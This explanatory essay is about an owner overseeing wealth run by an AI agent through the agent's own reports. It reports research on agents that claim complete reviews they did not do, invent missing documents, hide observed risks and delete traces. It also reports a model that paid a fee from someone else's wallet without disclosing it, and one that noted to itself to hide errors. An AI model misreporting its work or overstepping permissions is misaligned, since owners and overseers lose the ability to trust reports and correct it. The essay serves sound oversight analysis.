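# Relying on an AI agent's own reports to oversee its holdings

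## What an owner needs to learn about holdings run by an AI agent

AI agents are software systems, most built on large language models, that act on their own rather than only answering questions. They place orders, pay bills and move money between accounts. Finder, a consumer-finance site, lists five retail platforms that rolled out AI trading agents to customers in 2026. An owner with more varied property can have one agent run the securities, companies, buildings and bank accounts for months at a stretch. The owner then learns about the holdings mostly from the agent's reports.

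The *owner* is the person or body the agent acts for, which economists call the "principal". The *holdings* are everything the agent controls for the owner, including contracts and debts. A *report* is any account of the holdings that the agent writes, such as a quarterly summary, a dashboard it fills in or an answer to a question. The *log* is the record of the agent's actions that the surrounding software keeps while the agent works; the agent does not write it. An *outside record*, such as a bank's own statement, is kept by somebody else, so the agent cannot edit it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets out a theory of delegation in which the principal sees the agent through recorded traces and has no direct access to its internal condition. An owner who reads only reports sees the agent even less directly, because the agent has chosen what to include from those traces.

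A hypothetical owner has 20 million dollars, with 9 million in listed securities at two brokers, 5 million in three private companies, 4 million in rental property she holds through six companies, and 2 million in cash and crypto. One agent runs all of it. It makes 40,000 transactions a quarter, sends her a two-page report, and provides a dashboard she can open at any time. Reading every transaction at a minute each would take 667 hours, or nearly seventeen full-time weeks, which is longer than the thirteen weeks in a quarter.

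*Oversight* means that the owner can learn of a material problem (one important enough to change what she would decide) in time and with enough confidence to act, and that she has the power to act. Suppose one of the property companies has a mortgage that the bank may call in if rent falls too low, and a tenant leaves. She may never hear of it, or she may read an accurate account in the quarterly report five weeks after the bank's deadline for fixing the problem. If the dashboard shows a red warning that has been wrong four times before, she may not trust it enough to act. Better reports could fix these problems, but if only the agent can sign at the bank, she still can't pay in the missing money.

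### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists have long studied this position as the principal-agent problem. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided it into *hidden action* and *hidden information*. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because chance also affects the result. A patient cannot check whether a physician is as diligent as possible, and shareholders cannot observe in detail whether managers decide well. Similarly, if the owner's securities lose 4 percent in a bad quarter, she cannot tell from the loss whether the agent traded carelessly or the market fell. Under hidden information, the principal may see the action but not the observation on which the agent based it. If the agent sells a building because of a survey the owner has not seen, she cannot judge whether selling was right.

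*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents. A principal can see that an agent has placed forty orders without seeing the reasoning behind them, and the agent may have relied on a vendor's web page that she would have rejected as a source. Following the economists Jensen and Meckling, the same work lists three costs of delegation: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the *residual loss*, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. Giving the agent wider permission to act reduces monitoring costs, since the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss, since more actions can go wrong.

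In Arrow's discussion of monitoring, an agent takes an action *a*, and the outcome *x* depends on *a* and on chance. A further observation *y*, such as a report, is worth having if it conveys something about *a* that *x* does not already reveal. Arrow assumes that the principal sees *x*. The owner of the 20 million sees it only if she looks somewhere other than the dashboard, because the agent enters the portfolio's value there. The agent also writes the paragraph explaining that value, so she gets both *x* and *y* from the agent whose conduct they should reveal.

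### What changes when the agent is an AI

An AI agent can complete a mistake before anyone can read about it. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings instead. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, giving it 50,000 dollars and an instruction to "make no mistakes". Finder puts the loss at about a quarter of a million dollars, but its source for that figure is the bot's own account. The legal study *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that when a machine's action is fast and irrevocable, people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. Even hourly reports can't prevent such an action, so the owner needs to set a limit beforehand. She can then use reports only to check whether the limit held.

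Paying an AI agent for good results does not work either. Much of Arrow's essay concerns fee schedules that tie an agent's income to results, so that the agent has a reason to work well unobserved. An AI agent has no salary to adjust. *Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money", and the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. The paper also argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and a bonus does not help an agent handle a situation outside its training. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act in ways that their users do not want.

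An owner who hires a human to manage 20 million dollars gets reports from the manager, but she also hears from other people, who do not all depend on the manager's view of her affairs. A bookkeeper enters the payments, a lawyer keeps the leases, and someone at the bank might call about an odd transfer. If one agent does all those jobs, she gets only the agent's account. Software developers are already in this position. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes the primary account of the work. The study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the 435 reports it sampled.

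Although engineers can inspect software in a way that nobody can inspect a manager, an owner cannot yet count on such inspection when judging an AI agent's report. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that language models plausibly hold information about their tasks in internal representations that people cannot read off from the model's parameters, and that even a principal who could observe the internal states could not reliably infer the agent's intent from them. This is an argument from plausibility, and better tools may weaken it.

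### Four ways a report can fail

The most obvious failure is a *false statement*. For example, an agent might report that it has renewed the insurance of all six property companies when its log shows that five payments went through and the sixth bounced. A statement contradicted by the agent's own log is an *overclaim*, whatever the intent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' complaints, paraphrases one about an agent that had reported an update as done, though the user later found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged.

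An agent can make a false statement without lying. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that added calls to set up a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The agent had made the change, but the set-up routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user had restarted the server, met the same errors and complained. An agent can also claim more than its evidence supports without being wrong. If it has read one contractor's email and writes that the roof is sound, it may well be right. Yang and colleagues distinguish such claims from those that the record contradicts.

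An *omission* leaves out something that happened and adds nothing untrue. For example, the property section of an agent's report might cover rents and repairs but not mention that the owner's largest tenant has given notice. Omissions and false statements can both result from incomplete work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in its tests often left required files unread. Most reports on incomplete work misled the reader into believing the agent had read the files, either by claiming a complete review or by not disclosing the gap.

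Other facts are lost because a two-page report has no room for them. At 1,000 words, the report would have one word for every forty transactions. *Compression loss* is the information readers cannot recover once many facts have been reduced to a few. For example, the agent correctly writes that rental income across the six companies rose 3 percent. That would be true if all six had done a little better, but also if five had done well and the sixth could no longer pay its mortgage. The total includes the sixth company's figures, but the owner cannot work them out from it.

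*Selective framing* means choosing true facts, periods or comparisons that mislead the reader. For example, an agent might report that the securities have gained 6 percent since April, when April was the low point and they have lost 2 percent since January. An agent can do this without planning to deceive. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who credits a claimed success without examining the records rewards the report over the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce this kind of reporting. The same feedback would also favour choosing a flattering start date.

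Someone who checked the report sentence by sentence would catch the problem in the insurance example but not in the other three, because every sentence in those is true.

### Why a loyal agent is not enough

Now suppose that the agent wants nothing for itself and follows its instructions as it understands them. American agency law, as set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, requires more than honesty. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, when it knows that the principal "would wish to have" them or when they are material to the agent's duties. *Governing AI Agents* quotes this rule and notes that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". It is also hard for the agent to guess what the owner would wish to have. Say one of the three private companies signs a supply contract worth 30,000 dollars with a business that belongs to the owner's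 brother-in-law. She is in court with him but has never mentioned him to the agent. The contract is small compared with the 5 million dollars she has in private companies, so a sensible agent leaves it out of its report.

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, give this difficulty a formal shape. They study two delegations in a row: a client hires a wealth manager, and the manager hands work to an AI system, which they model as a faithful executor without interests of its own. In the classical theory the principal sets a payment rule and the agent then picks the effort that suits it best. Here the system picks an action *a* that scores highest on the objective it received, given the information it received:

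*a* ∈ argmax *F*(*a* | *I*)

*F* is the objective the manager wrote down, and *I* is the information that reached the system. So the principal now steers through specification instead of pay. Testing can find execution errors, where the system departs from the formula. The harder problems are in *F* and *I*. The client discloses part of her circumstances, the manager translates that part along with his own terms, and each step can drop or distort something, deliberately or in good faith.

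They use this to derive a limit that holds however powerful the system is. If two client situations produce the same input but no portfolio is best in both, a rule that uses only that input can guarantee the best choice in at most one of them. Their example is an entrepreneur who has 4 million euros from selling a business and must make a payment within the year. If the payment is 0.2 million, the best of three portfolios keeps 1.2 million liquid. If it is 1.8 million, only the portfolio with 2 million liquid is suitable. The system has the same input in both cases as long as the amount is undisclosed.

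Kurz and colleagues simulated eight decision states from four mandates, using an optimiser that followed its instructions exactly. When they set the client's liability to zero, as if nobody had mentioned it, two recommendations broke the client's liquidity requirement. When they left out the manager's terms, two recommendations exceeded his capacity to supervise. When they transmitted the wrong weight between the client's interests and the manager's, four choices changed, though all remained permissible. The researchers constructed the mandates themselves, so the counts illustrate how missing or wrong information can change recommendations, but not how often this happens in real firms.

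According to the study, a client who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whose interest it served. Even with complete specifications, the declared weights selected a higher service tier than the client's best option in six of the eight states, which cost the client 1,178 to 2,264 euros by the study's measure. The recommended portfolio was the same either way, so the client could not have detected the problem by examining it.

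Kurz and colleagues ask how what the principals know reaches the agent. The same reasoning applies to a report, which carries information from the agent to the owner. Suppose the agent would write the same report whether the largest tenant was staying or leaving, and the two cases call for different responses. The owner can then be sure of responding well in at most one of them, however carefully she reads. She could find out which case she faces by asking whether the tenant is staying, but only if she knew to ask.

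### The case for relying on reports, and the case against

The owner still has good reasons to rely on the reports. She can read them in perhaps twenty minutes a quarter, and she can understand them. Arrow held that real contracts are much simpler than theory recommends partly because complicated terms are hard to state, understand and verify, and any fuller account of 40,000 transactions would have the same problem. To check everything, she would have to do the agent's work herself. Arrow had also written in 1968 that a principal picks an agent for specialised knowledge and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

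The agent is the best-informed party about the holdings. A bank statement shows that 80,000 dollars left an account, but rarely why. If a tenant hints in an email that she may move out, no bank or broker has a record of it, but the agent could report it to the owner months before the rent stops.

An owner can also judge an agent by its outcomes over time. Arrow describes a result of the economist Roy Radner that a principal who keeps a running total of outcomes, and compares it with what proper conduct would have produced, will eventually detect an agent who persistently falls short, with little risk of accusing one who does not. Detection may take years if the owner sees four outcomes a year, and she can't use the method to judge a single ruinous transaction. The method also needs true outcomes, so she still faces the problem of who supplies *x*.

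An AI agent's reports rely on the same understanding of events as its actions. If the agent has misread the break clause in a lease, it will manage the building according to that misreading and repeat the error in its reports. The summary and the dashboard will agree with each other, but their agreement is not evidence that the agent read the lease correctly. Longer reports do little to fix this, because the owner's attention is limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* leaves open how many agents even a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

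The owner will have to rely on the agent's reports for most of the 40,000 transactions, because checking them any other way would cost too much. How far she should trust a given statement depends on how much she could lose if it is wrong or leaves something out. The agent's word is enough for a 300-dollar plumbing repair, but not when the agent might have pledged one of the brokerage accounts as security for a private company's loan, since the report could omit the pledge and millions could be at risk.

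## How much a clean report proves

The owner of the 20 million dollars receives a *clean* quarterly report, meaning one that lists no problems. How much this should reassure her depends on what the agent would have written if there had been a problem. The report is strong evidence that there were none if the agent reports nearly every problem, but it is no evidence if the agent would have sent the same report either way.

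Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be her estimate, before she opens the report, of the chance that a certain problem exists. Let *m* be the chance that the report would leave the problem out if it did exist. Assuming that the agent never reports a problem that isn't there, the chance that the problem exists after a clean report is

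*pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*)

Suppose she puts the chance that one of her six property companies has broken the terms of its mortgage at 10 percent. If the agent leaves out one such problem in ten, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it leaves out half of them, the chance is still about 5 percent, and if it leaves out eight in ten, the chance is about 8 percent, only slightly lower than before the report. So she needs a rough estimate of *m*. Researchers have measured something close to it in several settings, mostly with coding agents, and the figures are often nearer to eight in ten than to one in ten.

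### Reviews that left files unread

OverclaimBench, the test suite behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long reading jobs that they could have finished. Each of five tasks supplied a folder of 100 to 519 documents and asked for a one-page brief. Three tasks concerned code, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The other two concerned text, with one asking agents to vet 240 mathematical proofs and the other to turn a software team's backlog into a plan. Nothing in the set-up pushed the agents to lie. The tools worked, the prompts were neutral and asked the agents to describe how they had scoped the review, and each of the commercial models could take in any whole folder at once.

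The researchers then compared each brief with the record of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the agent had been shown even one line found only in that file. They ran eight commercial models, each in the software its maker ships with it, and four models whose weights anyone can download, with twenty runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

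In 774 of those runs, or 67.9 percent, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It disclosed the gap in only 152 of the 774 briefs. It claimed a complete review in 409 and didn't mention coverage in 213, so 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews misled the reader. That share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, and the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families disclosed gaps no more often than the weaker ones.

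A brief can be wrong about coverage and still contain everything that matters, so the researchers had planted between one and four serious defects in each folder, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects (720 of 1,237), against 32 percent (342 of 1,055) for agents that had opened every file. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, which may account for some of the gap, but the link between reading and finding defects is hard to dispute, because agents reported 83 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 2 percent of the others.

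The 32 percent is worrying because it comes from the runs that did best. The lenient standard partly explains it. Only 19.3 percent of all runs read every line. In the proof task, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. The runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the proof had contained it, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognises a familiar argument and reconstructs it instead of checking it. Leases are at least as formulaic as proofs, so if one of the owner's leases lets the tenant leave after one year instead of the usual five, an agent could read the clause and still report five.

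### From 32 percent to 37 percent

In these runs, a brief that discloses no gap raises the probability that the agent opened every file by about five percentage points, from 32 to 37 percent. Of the 1,140 runs, 366 were complete, which gives the overall rate of 32 percent. Assuming none of those 366 briefs disclosed a gap, since there was none to disclose, adding the 622 misleading briefs gives 988 with no disclosed gap. The 366 complete runs account for 37 percent of those.

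Even this generously assumes that complete runs never carried a caveat about coverage, though agents sometimes hedge about work they have done. If a fifth of the complete runs had carried one, complete and incomplete runs would have produced clean briefs equally often, and a clean brief would have been no evidence that a run was complete. An outright claim to have read everything is not much better evidence than silence. Even if every complete run had made that claim, it would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47 percent.

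An owner can believe her agent when it reports a problem, even if she doubts its clean reports. On the same assumption, a brief that discloses a gap always comes from an incomplete review. The 152 runs that disclosed one had missed 77 percent of the defects they were scored on. Those reviews were worse than the ones that claimed to be complete, but their readers knew to look further.

The five-point increase is an average, and it varies widely between models. A clean brief from Claude Opus 5 raises the chance that the review was complete from 39 to 52 percent. One from GPT-5.6-luna raises it from 22 to 23 percent, because that model disclosed a gap in only three of its 78 incomplete runs.

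A second experiment in the same work ran six of the models again, 600 times with an instruction to hand parts of the work to subagents (further copies that work under the main agent) and 600 times with an instruction not to. With delegation, complete reviews rose from 258 to 405, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 81 to 94 percent. A clean brief deserves more trust when the agents delegate, since on the same assumption about 69 percent of clean briefs then come from complete reviews, up from 48 percent. But a reader who knew only that the agents had delegated would already put the chance of a complete review at 67.5 percent, so the clean brief itself adds little confidence.

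### Problems that agents met and left out

The OverclaimBench agents could have done all the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines what agents report when they cannot. Each of its 200 simple tasks contains an obstacle, such as a broken reading tool or an attachment without the needed information. An honest agent would report the obstacle. The paper uses the term *agentic upward deception* for a final report that makes the work look more successful, measured against the user's goal, than it actually was.

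In the starkest setting, the user asked for an analysis of a document that did not exist online. Across eleven models, agents wrote a fake version and saved it as a file in 45 percent of cases on average, then usually analysed it as though they had downloaded it. The equivalent for an owner would be an agent that could not obtain a building's appraisal, so it wrote one itself and used it to value the property.

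Guo and colleagues argue that this differs from ordinary hallucination, because the record often shows the agent recognising that it is stuck before it invents a substitute. Most of the models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4, are at least a generation old, and GPT-5 never faked the missing document, so the 45 percent should not be read as a current rate. Instructions also affected the behaviour. An explicit demand for honesty cut the study's measure of it from 64 to 25 percent for one DeepSeek model, and from 83 to 50 percent for Kimi K2. Requiring a fixed output format raised the DeepSeek model's figure from 47.5 to 87.5 percent. An owner who insists that the agent fill in every box on a dashboard may therefore be encouraging it to make something up.

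Agents are more likely to report some obstacles than others. A developer working alone had a browser agent attempt four small tasks, such as logging in to a website, in a total of 160 runs. After each run, a check hidden from the agent compared the final state of the page with a condition set in advance. In 91 runs the task had failed and the agent reported success. It never reported a failure. For these failures, then, *m* was 1, and a clean report gave no information about whether the task had succeeded. The developer then tried a cruder obstacle, cutting the session halfway through the task so that the login page reappeared. One of the two models tested reported this failure in 18 of 20 runs, so its *m* was about 0.1.

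The exact numbers deserve little weight, because nobody else has repeated this test and it used fairly small models. The difference between loud and quiet failures still helps in reading a report on holdings. A bank that rejects a payment sends back an error, which the agent has to deal with before it can continue, but an option to extend a lease can lapse without any message to anyone. The owner therefore has better reason to rely on a clean report about the payment than about the option.

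An agent may also notice a problem, remark on it while working, and then leave it out of its report. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a routine data-processing job in a workspace containing a file the researchers had planted. If the agent's work happened to load that file, unauthorised code ran. The code only left a marker, but the agent had no assurance that it was harmless. The code ran at least once in 62 of the 90 trials, which covered 15 models.

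In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent's recorded text showed some awareness of the risk, but the final report mentioned the issue in only 13 trials. In at least 33 trials, therefore, the agent had noted something that it did not report to the user. Three of the 13 reports denied that the code had run, although a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. In ten trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end, so a user inspecting the workspace afterwards would have found no trace.

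"Awareness" here includes not only an explicit diagnosis but also a passing remark that the file did something extra when loaded, or a suspicion that the whole job was a test. The user had asked only for a data summary, so some agents may have considered the event irrelevant. That reason would be innocent, but it wouldn't help the owner much. If she asks for a report on rents, an agent with the same habit could leave out that a stranger had got into the account where the rents arrive.

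### A payment from someone else's wallet

On 26 June 2026, during training, OpenAI told an internal research model to update a prototype for crypto trading and install its contracts on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Installing contracts there requires a fee, paid in tokens that have no market value. According to the crypto news outlet The Block, which cites OpenAI's incident report, the company had not given the model a funded wallet or allowed it to spend from any wallet it found. The model found someone else's wallet and paid the fee from it.

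The agent's reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that using the funds was "acceptable", partly because the tokens were worthless. It finished the job and reported it as complete without mentioning whose funds had paid for it. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes the agent as having hidden the act, but also quotes OpenAI's wording, that the agent "did not disclose" it. OpenAI's wording is safer, because the published reasoning concerns whether to use the funds, and no quoted passage shows the model deciding to keep quiet.

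OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the company had expanded its internal monitoring that month. The clean report therefore went unchallenged for 91 days, even though OpenAI runs the model, keeps records of its reasoning and employs people to look for such incidents.

The owner could face a similar case. A contractor's bill falls due when the property company's account is short, so the agent pays it from the account that holds tenants' deposits and correctly reports that it has paid the contractor. The owner has no reason to ask where the money came from. A loyal agent could also make this error. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission, and an agent that considers a payment harmless may well consider it too minor to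 report. Nobody has shown that this explains the model's omission.

Other incidents look less innocent. On 16 September OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected behaviour, most of it from development and testing. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes a model in development that wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Some of the notes directed it to invent missing data. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes what appears to be the same case, and reports that the missing data were financial and that OpenAI said the model often followed its instructions to hide mistakes. An agent that writes itself such notes is doing more than leaving something out for lack of space, so not every misleading report comes from a slip. OpenAI also said that the six reports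 do not indicate how common such behaviour is, which means they cannot supply a value for *m*.

### Training that rewards apparent success

The usual explanation for all this is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing account of finished work, both earn the same score. This hardly matters on an easy task, since the agent does the work and then reports it. On a long and tedious task, however, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. A report that discloses a gap might even score lower than one that claims completeness, and training would then discourage disclosure.

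*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* separates two versions of this idea. In the first, called *specification gaming*, the grader failed to distinguish doing from claiming, and the model learned to satisfy the grader. In the second, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training therefore never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when someone assigns a long enough task. Developers need graders that inspect the work if the first version is right, but better graders would not be enough without harder training tasks if the second is.

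Some direct evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw more cheating on its hardest agent tasks, as the explanation would predict. The OverclaimBench results also fit. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material were about as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it.

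None of this tests the cause. A test would require training otherwise identical models with graders that do and do not check the work, then comparing the models' reports. The obvious remedy, rewarding models for admitting failure, has not clearly worked either. OpenAI trained o3 this way on impossible tasks and says the training reduced its false claims. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The effect of the training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to tasks that are only tedious, or OpenAI may not have trained the newer models in the same way.

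If the explanation is right, an agent's *m* varies with the task. It should be highest when the work is long and nobody checks the intermediate steps, so it should be higher for reading sixty leases than for paying a plumber.

### From code to holdings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software work, which is a fair reason to doubt that it applies to managing money. The reading tasks are the most relevant, because an agent reviewing leases, loan agreements or a private company's accounts also goes through several hundred documents to produce one page for someone who will not open them. Two of the five OverclaimBench tasks involved no code. The agents also failed by stopping early and not disclosing it, which has little to do with programming.

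This applies less well to payments and trades. A broker confirms or rejects an order and the agent sees the response, so many failures are easy to notice. But some failures produce no error, as in the wallet case, where the payment went through and the problem was whose money was used.

The starting rate does not carry over to the owner's transactions at all. Two thirds of the OverclaimBench runs were incomplete because the researchers wanted demanding tasks, after simpler folders had not reliably produced the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. Most of the owner's 40,000 transactions are short and routine, so she might reasonably start from a 99 percent chance that any one of them is in order. She would then be confident after a clean report whatever *m* is, but mostly because of that high starting rate.

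Figures from everyday use look milder, but they count different things. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes. Because that is a share of episodes, it doesn't show how often a session goes wrong. In a separate review of 8,600 real sessions, an AI judge found severe overselling of results in about 2 percent. This is far below 80 percent, but it counts only severe cases and divides them by all sessions, including the many in which the agent had no problem to report. Neither figure gives the share of problems that go unreported, which an owner needs in order to judge how much it means when an agent reports no problems.

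None of these experiments followed an agent that managed investments or property for months. Each report covered one job, whereas a quarterly summary has to leave out almost everything, so an omission in it is harder to judge. How much the summary should mention depends on what the owner specifies. The experiments also don't show whether an agent reports more fully when it knows that the owner also receives the bank's statements.

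She can roughly estimate *m* for her own agent by keeping a list. Each time she learns of a problem from someone else, such as the bank, a tenant or her accountant, she adds it to the list and checks whether the agent had already reported it. Suppose that after two years the list has twelve problems, and the agent had reported nine of them. Its *m* would be about a quarter, and a clean report would lower her estimate of the chance of a mortgage problem from 10 percent to roughly 3 percent. With only twelve cases, though, the true value of *m* could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the list leaves out problems that neither the agent nor anyone else mentioned to her.

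## Deciding what the summary and the dashboard must show

A two-page summary of 40,000 transactions leaves out nearly all of them. Unless the owner has specified what it must contain, the agent decides, and she has no standard for judging whether anything missing should have been included. Any summary loses detail, but she can choose what this one keeps by working out beforehand which differences in her holdings would change her decisions.

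### The same 20 million

Suppose the report values the holdings at 20 million dollars after debts. The owner might have 20 million in assets and owe nothing, or have 30 million in assets and owe 10 million. If asset values fall by 20 percent, she has 16 million left if she has no debt. With the debt, her assets are worth 24 million and she still owes 10 million, so she has 14 million left, before interest and any sales the lender forces.

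The debt also affects what she should do before the fall. If the lender can demand repayment once the loan exceeds 40 percent of the assets' value, she would want cash ready, because the fall takes the loan from 33 to 42 percent. With no debt, she could leave everything invested. She can't tell which to do if the report gives only the 20 million.

Many different states of the holdings can produce the same summary, and even an expert who reads only the summary can't tell them apart. As with the tenant who may be staying or leaving, this matters only if those states call for different decisions. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, proves that a summary that never misleads its reader about what to do must distinguish any two situations that need different actions. It need not distinguish any others, so one word could be enough for a single yes-or-no decision.

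Real summaries fall short of this, and Walsh also shows how to calculate what the shortfall costs. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has borrowed heavily. Keeping an extra million in cash costs her 30,000 dollars a year in lost returns. Not having it costs her 400,000 on average if there is debt, and nothing if there isn't. If the report doesn't mention debt, her cheapest policy is always to keep the cash, since never keeping it would cost 40,000 a year on average. If the report disclosed the debt, she would keep the cash only when she needed it, at an average cost of 3,000 a year, so the omission costs her 27,000 dollars a year.

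### Why analysis cannot restore what a summary lost

The owner might hope that a clever reader, or another AI, could work the debt out from the summary. Information theory rules this out with the *data-processing inequality*. Let *X* be the state of the holdings, *Y* the records the agent works from, and *Z* a report written from those records alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* explains that processing data cannot create information about where the data came from. This limit also applies to a chart or analysis made from the report. A reader who also has a bank statement can learn more because she has a source besides the report.

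If the two sides are equal, the summary has lost nothing about *X*, and statisticians call it *sufficient*. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, give the example of a coin that has one of two known biases. After many tosses, the number of heads is as informative about the bias as the full sequence. But the count wouldn't help someone who suspected that the coin had been swapped halfway through, since only the order of heads and tails would show that. Similarly, a year's total rent may be all the owner needs to estimate her tax, but it won't show that a tenant has begun to pay late.

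A summary can leave out a great deal and still be sufficient for a decision, and adding information does not always make it more useful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses pairs of signals in which one carries less information about the underlying state, whatever the probabilities of the states, but is more useful for some decision. Ten pages about repairs may contain more information than one line about debt, but they won't help the owner decide how much cash to keep.

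### How little of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) measures how much of an agent's work its reports cover. It uses 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers had coding agents work on real projects. For each session, it compares up to three records: the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions, and its final message to the user.

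They defined *omission* as the share of logged actions that no claim in the final message refers to. It averaged 90.6 percent, so the reports referred to about one action in eleven on average. To measure *recoverability*, they gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They then scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and wrongly added actions. The average score was 0.20, so the model could reconstruct little of the log from the report alone.

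Low coverage alone is not a fault in a summary. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With those numbers, the recoverability score couldn't exceed 0.13 even if a reader correctly inferred one action from each claim. Coverage was also weakly related to the quality of the work. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. A report that mentions 20 of the owner's 40,000 transactions could include everything she needs, while one that lists 5,000 rent payments could leave out that the agent had pledged a brokerage account.

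More worryingly, the study found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log. When an agent had followed its plan, the reported sequence tended to match the log more closely. Agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average. Across all sessions, the reports did not lean towards either the plan or the log overall. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim to know why the reports follow this pattern, and they measured the order and type of actions, not whether the reported results were true.

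An owner might approve a plan in January to refinance two buildings and sell a third. If the agent then refinances only one and sells nothing, its report may still read too much like the plan. She should ask for a list of the planned steps, each with the log entry that shows it was completed or the word "abandoned", and a second list of major steps that were not in the plan.

### Summaries of summaries

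An agent with this much to manage may divide the work among subagents. One might read the tenants' files, another might use those notes to summarise each property company, and a third might combine the six summaries for the main agent, which would write to the owner. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes subagents that can call further subagents and return only essential information to the agent above them. *Context Cartography* (2026) examined an architecture in which users had no setting to control how much the subagents filtered out.

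If each of these four layers keeps a fact with probability 0.9, and the losses are independent, the fact reaches the owner with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The losses probably aren't independent. If every layer runs on the same model and judges importance in the same way, a fact that passes the lowest layer will usually pass the others, and more than 66 percent of facts will reach the owner. But the same kinds of fact will be left out every quarter.

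Research on *context compaction* shows which kinds of instruction a summary might lose. When a long job reaches the limit of how much text an agent can work with at once, the software has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the next summary kept each of 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

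Repeated summarizing lost more rules. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one rule on average was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a summary dropped a user's requirement for approval, and the agent then deleted ten emails without asking.

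The owner's reporting rules are instructions about how to work, which tend to get lost in summaries. An agent that followed her format in January may have lost half of it by June, even though no one changed the format. The surrounding software should therefore give the agent the full rules each time it writes a report.

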